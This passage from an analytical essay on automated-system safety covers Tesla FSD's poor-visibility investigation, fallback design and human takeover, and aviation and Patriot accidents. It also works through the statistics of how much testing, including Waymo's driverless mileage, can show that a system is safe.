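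In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Detection and fallback therefore both appear to have failed, since a warning just before impact leaves the driver no time to react.

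Tesla began developing an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. In April 2025 Tesla also announced "direct photon-counting", which, according to NHTSA's summary of Tesla's claim, eliminates the loss of performance in glare. Tesla's broader defence, made to regulators and in court, is that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*).

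Even by Tesla's analysis, the update might have made no difference in six of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and was concerned that the updated version also failed to warn drivers properly. However, nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not give a crash rate, and people also crash in fog and glare. The number of crashes may be higher, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying them consistently.

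NHTSA's next questions, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, concern the trade-off between missed and false alarms. The agency asks for the alert thresholds and for the time between the first sign of poor visibility, its detection and the warning. It asks whether changes that reduced needless braking in poor visibility led to more missed hazards. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. False alarms annoy drivers less when the alert is quieter, but drivers may also overlook a real warning.

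KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reports that NHTSA must complete an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 requests, including those on driver alerts and false braking. The agency is examining six more incidents. It has announced no findings from Tesla's answers and no recall from this investigation.

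### Stopping, slowing or changing controller

The simplest fallback after detecting a fault is to stop, but whether that is safe depends on the situation as well as the machine. A car can stop safely on a quiet street, but in a motorway lane a stopped car is a hazard. An aircraft has to keep flying. An implanted defibrillator can withhold a shock, which is safe if the patient's rhythm is harmless but may be fatal if it is not.

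Choosing the wrong fallback can injure someone who has survived the first failure. In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

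Asking a person for help can also fail when one event makes many vehicles need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo said its cars could treat such junctions as four-way stops but sometimes sent requests for staff to confirm, and there were so many requests at once that some cars had to wait in the road.

Reduced operation is often better. With the 0.35-second delay and the braking assumed earlier, a car at 30 metres per second needs about 75 metres to stop. If fog cuts its clear view to 40 metres, it must travel at about 21 metres per second (48 mph) or less to stop within that distance. A car that detects the fog and slows to that speed can keep going without identifying every object in advance.

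A system can also switch to a simpler controller. Sha (2001) describes this design, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It has three parts:

1. A complex controller performs well, but its developers cannot prove that it is safe.
2. A simple controller performs less well, but engineers can analyse it thoroughly and establish the set of states from which it can recover.
3. A switch checks whether the system is about to leave that set. If so, it hands control to the simple controller while recovery is still possible.

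In the fog example, the complex controller could be a learned model that chooses the car's speed and path, while the simple controller brakes in a straight line. The switch allows the learned model to do anything that leaves enough clear road to stop, so nobody needs to understand why the model made a choice. Sha's own example is the Boeing 777, whose more advanced flight controls have a backup based on the older, well-proven design of the 747.

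Simplex protects against a faulty program much better than against bad input. If the camera reports 100 metres of clear road when there are only 40, the switch will not detect the danger, and the simple controller would have the wrong distance too. The protection is stronger when the switch and the simple controller have their own sensors.

An independent backup might have prevented the Uber crash in Tempe or made it less severe. The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled that system whenever its own software was driving, partly to prevent conflicting brake commands. The NTSB's final report describes Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the crash with the Volvo braking switched on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product, but the result is plausible because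 Uber's sensors had also detected the pedestrian in time.

### The person as fallback

Handing control to a person makes sense only if the person can take over in the time left. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The average takeover time was 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking at something other than the road. They responded faster if the situation was urgent or they had practised a takeover before.

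At 30 metres per second, a car travels just over 80 metres in 2.7 seconds. Even at the reduced speed of 21 metres per second, it travels 57 metres, more than the 40 metres of clear road in the fog example. A driver who had to take over first could not stop for an obstacle there, although the machine could.

These times also end when the driver first acts, and regaining good control takes longer. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), drivers who could take over at their own pace took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Most of this evidence comes from simulators, where drivers know that researchers are watching and that nobody can get hurt. Drivers on a real road might respond faster out of fear, or more slowly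 after months of uneventful driving.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why operators are often unready to take over. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including the rare failures they did not foresee. Handling these failures takes more skill than routine work, but skills fade without practice. The operator must also watch a system that almost never fails, and people cannot keep up that kind of attention for more than about half an hour.

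Bainbridge argued that when a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more information more quickly than a person, the person cannot check that decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. This applies directly to split-second control. She argued from experience and earlier research rather than from an experiment, and she expected good training and displays to reduce some of the problems.

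Later experiments support her on over-reliance. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with accurate instruments, and also gave half of them an automated aid. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to point out, while those without it missed 3 per cent. The aid had been reliable until then, so trusting it was reasonable, but the students stopped looking at instruments that would have shown them the events. Trained pilots might do better, though the officer on the USS Vincennes who passed on a false report of a descent made a similar mistake.

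The evidence from roads is less systematic. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* cites an NBC News count of 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. The count doesn't measure how common this is, and some of the videos may be staged. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes a Tesla that drove through a motorway closure in California on 13 October 2026 and seriously injured two police officers. The driver reportedly said he was asleep with FSD on, but investigators have not confirmed that it was active.

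Tesla uses a cabin camera to check that drivers are watching the road. According to Digital Trends, Tesla warns in its manual that this monitoring does not work in poor light, or if sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Bad input can therefore also undermine the check on the driver, who is the system's fallback. Tesla requires drivers to be fully attentive, but it has been less consistent about this in public. NHTSA lists a company post saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks Tesla whether such claims imply more capability than the system has.

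### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the BEA's final report (2012), the accident began when ice crystals blocked the probes measuring airspeed. The flight computers detected that the measured speeds no longer agreed and stopped using them. They disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and switched the flight controls to a mode without protection against stalling.

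The detection had worked. The false speed readings lasted only about a minute, and the crew could have kept the aircraft safe during that time by roughly holding its existing pitch and thrust. Instead, the copilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to almost 38,000, lost speed and stalled. It hit the water 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

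Another input check made the stall warning misleading and the stall harder to recognise. The warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped although the aircraft was still stalled. The computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which was a sensible rule because its designers did not expect an airliner to fly that slowly. When the copilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right action, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

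The crew had several minutes, so most of the fall did not call for split-second decisions, but the handover came without notice, at night and in turbulence. Neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speeds. Crews kept control after similar failures on other flights that the BEA studied, so the handover did not make the accident inevitable. But the pilots had to take over when the aircraft was hardest to fly and they had the least information and protection.

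### The Patriot shootdowns

In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew. The British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004) reports that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The classification rules were broad enough to fit an aircraft descending towards the battery. The Tornado's identification equipment was probably not working, so the battery received no reply identifying it as friendly.

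The battery's crew had about one minute to decide. They believed they were the target, lacked good communications with other units, and had trained to react quickly and trust the system. According to the British inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its path was about to change. But waiting would have been a serious risk if the aircraft had really been a missile.

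On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had reported an incoming ballistic missile. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) reports that a commander ordered the launchers made ready but did not order anyone to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, making the launchers ready was enough to start the attack.

The US Defense Science Board's *Patriot System Performance* (2005) criticised largely automatic operating methods and called for more human oversight. It also noted the base-rate problem: coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, so the radars had millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. All nine engagements appear to have succeeded, which is evidence for automatic fire against real missiles. The failure was using much the same approach where many friendly aircraft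 were flying.

A person nominally approved the attack on the Tornado but had no independent evidence to question the classification. Another approval step would have done little without better communications or working identification equipment.

### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals between aircraft to coordinate opposite manoeuvres, then tells each crew what to do. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, described the sequence of events in its final report (2004).

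| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The air traffic controller told the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller, unaware of the TCAS instructions, repeated his order to the Tupolev |
| 0 | The aircraft collided while both were descending |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the TCAS command to climb, but the captain followed the controller's instruction instead. The controller was working alone at two screens, and the telephone lines and a conflict warning were not working normally because of maintenance. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left.

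The Tupolev crew had some basis for following the controller instead of TCAS. The BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's manual gave considerable weight to air traffic control. The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS while the other followed the controller. Either source would probably have kept them apart if both crews had followed it. In 2003, the UN's aviation agency made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller tells them to do the opposite.

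TCAS warns early enough to leave the final maneuver to the pilot. Its designers allow the crew about five seconds to respond to the first instruction, whereas a car about to hit a child may have less than one second.

### Who should decide

These accidents support deciding before an emergency who will have authority, and giving it to only one party at a time. Authority should go to the party that will have better information and enough time to use it. If the machine detects that its input may be wrong and nobody is ready to take over, it should take the simple action likely to do the least harm while it alerts a person.

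At Überlingen, this rule would give authority to TCAS, because it had fresher information than the controller and could coordinate both aircraft. On Air France 447, the fallback would hold pitch and thrust until the pilots were ready. The Patriot would hold fire unless the threat was independently confirmed when friendly aircraft were common, and could fire automatically when an attack was likely and the sky was otherwise clear. People would still die if a real missile came at an unexpected moment.

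The rule's main weakness is that designers must judge in advance who will be better informed. Boeing misjudged this when it relied on crews to counter MCAS, and Bainbridge warned that designers' errors can become a major source of problems for operators. The three cases also come from accidents, so they do not show how often the same arrangements prevent accidents.

A human veto is one way to correct such misjudgements. It need not mean that a person approves every action, only that the person can stop one. Suppose a fraction *w* of a machine's activations are wrong. The person stops a fraction *h* of those, but also stops a fraction *g* of the correct ones. If a false activation does harm *F* and a missed one does harm *M*, the veto reduces total harm when

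*whF* > (1 − *w*)*gM*

A person with a veto might stop half of the false activations and 2 per cent of the correct ones. If 1 per cent of activations are false, the veto helps only when a false activation does at least four times as much harm as a missed one. If half are false, it helps even when a false activation does only a twenty-fifth as much harm. This calculation assumes that using the veto takes no extra time, which is roughly true for a missile crew with several minutes to decide but false for emergency braking.

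A human veto is therefore easiest to justify when the machine is often wrong in the current conditions, the action cannot be undone, and the person has separate information and time to use it. All three conditions held in September 1983, when satellites indicated to Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, that five American missiles had been launched. He doubted that an attack would begin with so few, knew that ground radar had not confirmed them, and correctly reported a false alarm. The law may also require human control to keep a person responsible, whatever the error rates.

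A veto can also work against a machine that repeats its mistake. The day before Lion Air 610 crashed, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. When MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, the pilots, helped by a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, switched off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser. They then flew by hand to Jakarta and landed safely. They needed to recognise the pattern and have a switch that would stop it, but they did not have to act before the machine's first error.

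## How much testing it takes to show that a system is safe

According to the argument from validation, a system should be proven safe before it is trusted. The most direct proof would be a long record of operation without a serious failure, and a short calculation shows how long that record must be.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a fleet of cars causes deaths at random, at an average rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is then e^(−*rn*). A clean record is convincing if a fleet with an unacceptable rate would have been unlikely to produce it. For a confidence level *C*, that chance must be at most 1 − *C*, so

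*n* ≥ −ln(1 − *C*)/*r*

To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is below the limit, the fleet must drive, without a death, three times the average distance between deaths at that limit. The factor of three comes from −ln(0.05), which is almost exactly 3.

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. The distance rises to 422 million miles at 99 per cent confidence and falls to 64 million at 50 per cent, a level that carmakers sometimes use for components.

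"95 per cent confidence" means that a fleet at or above the limit would have a record this good at most one time in 20, not that there is a 95 per cent chance that the fleet is safe.

Each death in the record increases the distance. The figures below come from the same assumption that deaths occur at random and independently.

| Deaths in the record | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million (95% confidence) |
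|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Engineers can also count emergencies instead of miles. To show that an automatic brake misses fewer than one emergency in 1,000, they need about 3,000 emergencies without a miss. They could stage these on a track if the staged emergencies were realistic enough. False activations are harder to test this way because they can happen at any moment of ordinary driving. To show that there is fewer than one per million miles, engineers need 3 million miles of driving without one.

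### Showing that a machine is better than people

Few people would accept a new machine merely because it was no worse than the average driver. If *h* is the human rate and *λ* the machine's true rate, Kalra and Paddock calculate the distance needed to show an improvement as

*n* = *λ*((1.645 + 0.842)/(*h* − *λ*))²

The value 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 per cent, and 0.842 gives a fleet that really is better an 80 per cent chance of passing the test. The gap between the two rates is squared, so halving a small gap roughly quadruples the test distance.

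| What the fleet must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

For a 5 per cent reduction in deaths, the distance is 215 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars nearly 10,000 years.

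A large improvement is much easier to show than a small one, though these figures are often quoted as if they applied to any improvement. A fleet with 80 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers would have an 87 per cent chance of passing after about 580 million miles, because it would probably have caused no more than two deaths by then. For injuries, the equivalent distance is only about 8 million miles. A developer could drive that far before launch with supervisors on board, but each time a supervisor took over, the developer would have to judge what the car would have done otherwise.

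The human benchmark also depends on the year and on who is counted, although it is a fixed number in the formula. Kalra and Paddock note that the American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars came to protect people better in crashes. Their benchmark includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate. Leaving them out would lower the benchmark and so require a longer test.

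### A billion flight hours

Aviation's best-known requirement is much stricter, allowing less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the zero-failure rule, showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes 3 billion hours, which is about 340,000 years of non-stop flying for one aircraft, or about 340 years for a thousand.

The requirement is strict but reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a system that just meets this limit would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An airliner has many critical systems, so if each had a looser limit, their combined failures would soon cause crashes.

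Even a successful airliner's whole service history is far too short to show that a system is safe enough. The Airbus A330 and A340 had flown about 28 million hours when investigators reported on Qantas 72. If no system on them had ever failed dangerously, that record would have supported a claim of at most one dangerous failure in about 9 million hours, which is still roughly a hundred times the acceptable rate.

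*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies being tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

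They found one exception, a system that receives only one input a day. If testing each input takes a tenth of a second, testers can work through centuries of use quickly and reach the same target in about 1.3 years. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so testing them this way saves no time.

### Attempts to shorten the test

Developers find faults, remove them and test again, so they might hope to predict the final failure rate from the improvement so far. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent at the first stage recorded to 0.08 per cent by the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight target once developers had removed 23 faults, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

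Reliability improves more slowly as testing goes on because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military-style command and control system whose estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

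Another proposal was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Testers could then measure the failure rate of each version and calculate the much lower rate of the combined system.

The calculation assumes that the versions fail independently, as it did for redundant sensors. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, described by Butler and Finelli, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this can happen even when teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others, so an input that causes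 one version to fail is more likely to cause another to fail.

Testing whether the versions fail independently can also take too long to be practical. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. In a hundred years of testing, testers would probably see no joint failure. They might conclude that the versions were independent and that the system was about 300 times safer than it was.

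Both papers make a strong case that testing cannot demonstrate failure rates near one in a billion hours, but neither shows that testing is useless for more modest targets. Littlewood and Strigini say that statistical methods can often predict modest reliability accurately, and that a moderately dependable machine may be enough where people doing the same job fail often. A system that hasn't been proven safe also isn't necessarily dangerous. According to *Design for Validation*, the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority admitted that it could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. Airlines have since flown thousands of these aircraft, and most of the A320 accidents described earlier had causes besides software.

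### What 271 million driverless miles can support

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up from 170.7 million six months earlier. At that rate, about 17 million miles a month, it probably passed RAND's figure of 275 million in early July.

The table uses Waymo's crash count and its own human benchmark. The Poisson interval is the range of average counts that could plausibly have produced the observed count.

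| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | 95% Poisson interval for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 157 to 212 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.6 to 8.8 |

Chance cannot explain a gap this large in injury crashes. The benchmark could be wrong, but even the much lower human rate that Teoh and colleagues calculated, 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, gives about 404 expected crashes. The mileage therefore supports the claim that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on the streets they served.

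The result for serious injuries is also strong, though it is based on three crashes. Waymo doesn't count a crash in this category until it has the police report, so the true number may be higher. About 40 more crashes would have to be missing before the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

It is not yet clear whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo says its cars have driven too few miles for a statistically significant result, and it does not publish fatal crashes separately. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. In January 2025, however, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in one of the others.

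| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Observed rate per 100 million miles | Highest rate consistent with the record (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 2.86 |

Every figure in the last column is above the human rate of 1.09. With one fatal crash, Waymo's observed rate is about a third of the human rate, but its true rate could still be more than 50% higher than the human rate.

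The comparison with 1.09 is also rough, because that national figure includes motorways, which Waymo leaves out of its crash comparison, and counts deaths rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national figure counts one death against both cars' miles, while a Waymo car in that crash would have the whole death counted against its own miles. A benchmark that counted vehicles would be higher and so easier to beat.

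The count also includes crashes regardless of who was to blame. The Waymo car in San Francisco was standing still when the other car hit it. Excluding such crashes would make the record a better measure of the machine's decisions, but only if researchers also excluded them from the human figures.

If Waymo's cars cause 80 per cent fewer deaths, the fleet should have a good chance of showing it once it has driven about 580 million miles. At its early 2026 pace, it would reach that total around the start of 2028. Showing an improvement of only 20 per cent would take more than 50 years at that pace.

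### One record, many systems

The zero-failure rule assumes that the system doesn't change, but Waymo regularly updates its software and opens service in new cities. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because separating them by release would leave too few for each comparison. If a release ran for one month, its 17 million miles would be enough to compare injury crashes, since about 11 would be expected, against 64 for human drivers over the same distance. But a month without a death would show only that the release caused fewer than about 18 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 16 times the human rate.

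Some of the miles driven on earlier releases should still count, since most updates change only part of the system. Waymo's injury crash rate also did not rise as it expanded. Subtracting its December totals from its June totals gives 61 injury crashes in about 100 million miles, or 0.61 per million, compared with 0.71 before. Still, Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, so trusting a new version requires confidence that the change introduced no dangerous fault.

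They also found no reliable way to transfer a measured failure rate from one environment to another. A new city's own record may be too short to help much. In Atlanta, a recent addition to its figures, Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had. But its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there, over which human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have had none about 15 per cent of the time. The mileage is also poor evidence about driving in snow, because none of the cities in the data has much of it.

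### Dangers that have not happened yet

Dangerous kinds of bad input can be missing from a system's driving record. Suppose some combination of low sun, a dirty sensor and an unusual vehicle occurs once in 500 million miles, and the car kills one person every time. There is a 58 per cent chance that this would not have happened in Waymo's 271 million miles. Yet this one fault would add 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, almost a fifth of the rate for human drivers, and a system may have many such faults.

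Mileage is a particularly poor measure of the risk of faults that affect the whole fleet at once. The 2025 power cut in San Francisco left many Waymo cars waiting for help on the same evening. A faulty update or a widespread attack on satellite navigation could do more harm. A thousand cars driving for a day provide only one day's evidence about how often such events happen, however many miles they cover. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, and by the zero-failure rule, six years without a fleet-wide disaster show only that such disasters happen less often than about once every two years.

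### Miles driven after launch

Waymo had to decide whether to launch before most of its safety evidence existed. According to Teoh and colleagues, its cars drove only 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020, 70,000 in San Francisco in 2022 and 140,000 in Los Angeles in 2023. Even with no failures, 74,000 miles would suggest only that the failure rate is below about one in 25,000 miles. Waymo also had other evidence, including supervised test miles, but the low crash rates it published later could not have justified the first launches.

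Waymo accepts this distinction. It says it uses methods other than crash figures to decide whether a release is safe enough, and later checks that judgement against the figures.

According to the argument from validation, testing before use cannot supply the necessary proof. The figures support this for deaths and catastrophic flight-control failures. Testing could supply enough proof for injury crashes, however, if the machine is much better than people and the developer can fund several million supervised miles. Kalra and Paddock suggest limited pilot schemes as a compromise, since these collect evidence while exposing fewer people to the risk.

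### Starting from prior evidence

The zero-failure rule does not use anything known about a system before its first mile. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, an estimate of how probable each failure rate is before testing, and updates it as test results come in.

With no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini show that a program which has run for *t*₀ hours without failure has this chance of running for another *t*:

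*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half. In a simple version of their model, prior evidence acts like *b* extra hours of clean running, so after *t*₀ clean hours of testing, the chance of another *t* is (*b* + *t*₀)/(*b* + *t*₀ + *t*). They consider a developer who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants an even chance of a million more without failure. This requires a *b* of 999,000, which means the developer must believe almost the whole claim before testing starts.

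Past success with the same methods only partly justifies such a belief. If a company's methods have worked on all of its last *n* products and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success on the next product at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve.

A full prior also needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can honestly supply all of those probabilities. Littlewood, Strigini and others later developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with that statement.

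Suppose design analysis and earlier tests make an assessor confident, with probability *θ*, that a fleet's death rate is at most *ε*. The claim to prove is that the rate is no higher than a larger limit, *r*. In the least favourable case, a good fleet has a rate of exactly *ε*, and a bad one is only just above *r*, where it is most likely to escape notice. After *n* miles without a death,

confidence in the claim = *θ*e^(−*εn*) / (*θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*rn*))

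The table takes *r* as the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and *ε* as a tenth of that.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most a tenth of the human rate | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it is no higher than the human rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 441 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

Good prior evidence can thus replace hundreds of millions of miles of testing, but weak evidence doesn't reduce the requirement below RAND's 275 million. Confidence here means the probability that the claim is true, which is not quite what it means in RAND's calculation.

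The reduction in testing is only as reliable as the prior confidence it rests on. If an assessor claims 90 per cent confidence at the start when the evidence justifies only 50, then 76 million clean miles justify 68 per cent confidence rather than 95. The last row shows a further risk, which is that an assessor who starts out confident enough needs no operating record at all.

With 90 per cent prior confidence, 271 million miles without a death would raise confidence in the claim to 99 per cent. If there is a death, the least favourable prior becomes one in which a good fleet has a death rate of zero. The death disproves that, so confidence in the claim falls to zero. To avoid this, the assessor must also state the lowest death rate that any real fleet could achieve. With one death, confidence would be 63 per cent if that minimum is a hundredth of the human rate and 88 per cent if it is a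 twentieth, so the assessor needs good evidence for the minimum as well.

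## Evidence other than operating hours, and what regulators require

Before launch, a developer can drive enough miles to show that a much safer machine causes fewer injuries than people do, but not enough to show that it causes fewer deaths. According to the third premise of the argument from validation, no other evidence available before launch can show that either. The other evidence comes from scenario tests, deliberately introduced faults, simulation and mathematical proof, which a developer can combine in a safety case.

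### Scenario tests

A scenario test puts the system in a chosen situation, such as another car running a red light, and checks what it does. Waymo's collision-avoidance testing covers emergencies that other road users start. Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo used more than 13,000 scenarios for driverless service in San Francisco and Phoenix, and that 48 per cent of them involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Many scenarios began as sensor recordings from a test track. Engineers can change the positions or speeds of the other road users to make the conflict more urgent, then run new software on the altered scenario.

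Waymo sorts the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict and road user. To pass, the software must do at least as well as a model of an attentive driver in every group, both in the number of collisions and in the number likely to cause serious injury. A collision counts as likely to cause serious injury if the probability is at least 10 per cent for an adult pedestrian, or 1.5 per cent for a child. Because each group is scored separately, good results with cars cannot offset poor ones with pedestrians. Waymo reports that its system passed, but a system can pass and still do worse than the driver model in individual scenarios.

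The main weakness is that the scenario set may be incomplete. Waymo checked its set against 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken over on the road. The set did not cover 106 of them (25 per cent), including 46 that involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Waymo added the missing scenarios, but the set had probably missed others too.

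These tests cover some poor input, since the recordings contain ordinary sensor noise and Waymo repeated the whole set in simulated light fog. They exclude sensor failures, such as a frozen camera or a wrong timestamp, which Waymo leaves to hazard analysis and hardware tests. A pass therefore supports the argument from speed but does little to counter the argument from bad input.

### An independent test of Autoware

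Waymo chose its own scenarios and pass mark, but outsiders can also test a system, even without seeing its code. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program, on 14 skills in simulation. The researchers based the test cases on recorded human driving and graded them by how hard the car would have to brake. The program drove each case three times. It failed a case if it collided in any of the three runs, and it failed a skill if it failed any of that skill's cases.

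Autoware passed six skills and failed eight. The table shows some of the results.

| Situation | Runs | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 108 | 0 |
| Pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 150 | 0 |
| Autoware turns left across oncoming traffic | 273 | 7 |
| Oncoming car drifts into Autoware's lane | 153 | 109 |
| Another car turns left across Autoware's path | 297 | 165 |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 99 | 78 |

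In 63 of the 165 collisions with left-turning cars, the other car began its turn less than 0.3 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to prevent the crash. In the other 102, Autoware had between 1.85 and 3.86 seconds to respond and was travelling at only 5 metres per second (11 mph). Braking immediately at 1.4 metres per second squared, about a fifth of what a car can manage on a dry road, would have prevented these collisions. Autoware began braking a median of 2.3 seconds late in 79 of them and never braked in the other 23. Excluding the 63 unavoidable collisions, it still collided in 44 per cent of the remaining runs.

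Bad sensor data cannot explain these failures, because the researchers bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave the program the true position of every object. As at Tempe, the system received the information it needed but processed it badly. Because perception was bypassed, the assessment did not test how Autoware handles bad input.

In a second test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town. Liu and colleagues estimated a rate of 3 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also exposed a bug that left the car stuck in a roundabout when another vehicle edged in. Autoware's developers then fixed the bug.

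Autoware is mainly a research platform, so these results are poor evidence about commercial robotaxis. On a real track, a Tesla running its Full Self-Driving software passed all ten cases the researchers tried. But even if those ten cases were a random sample, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate was below 26 per cent.

### Feeding the system bad data on purpose

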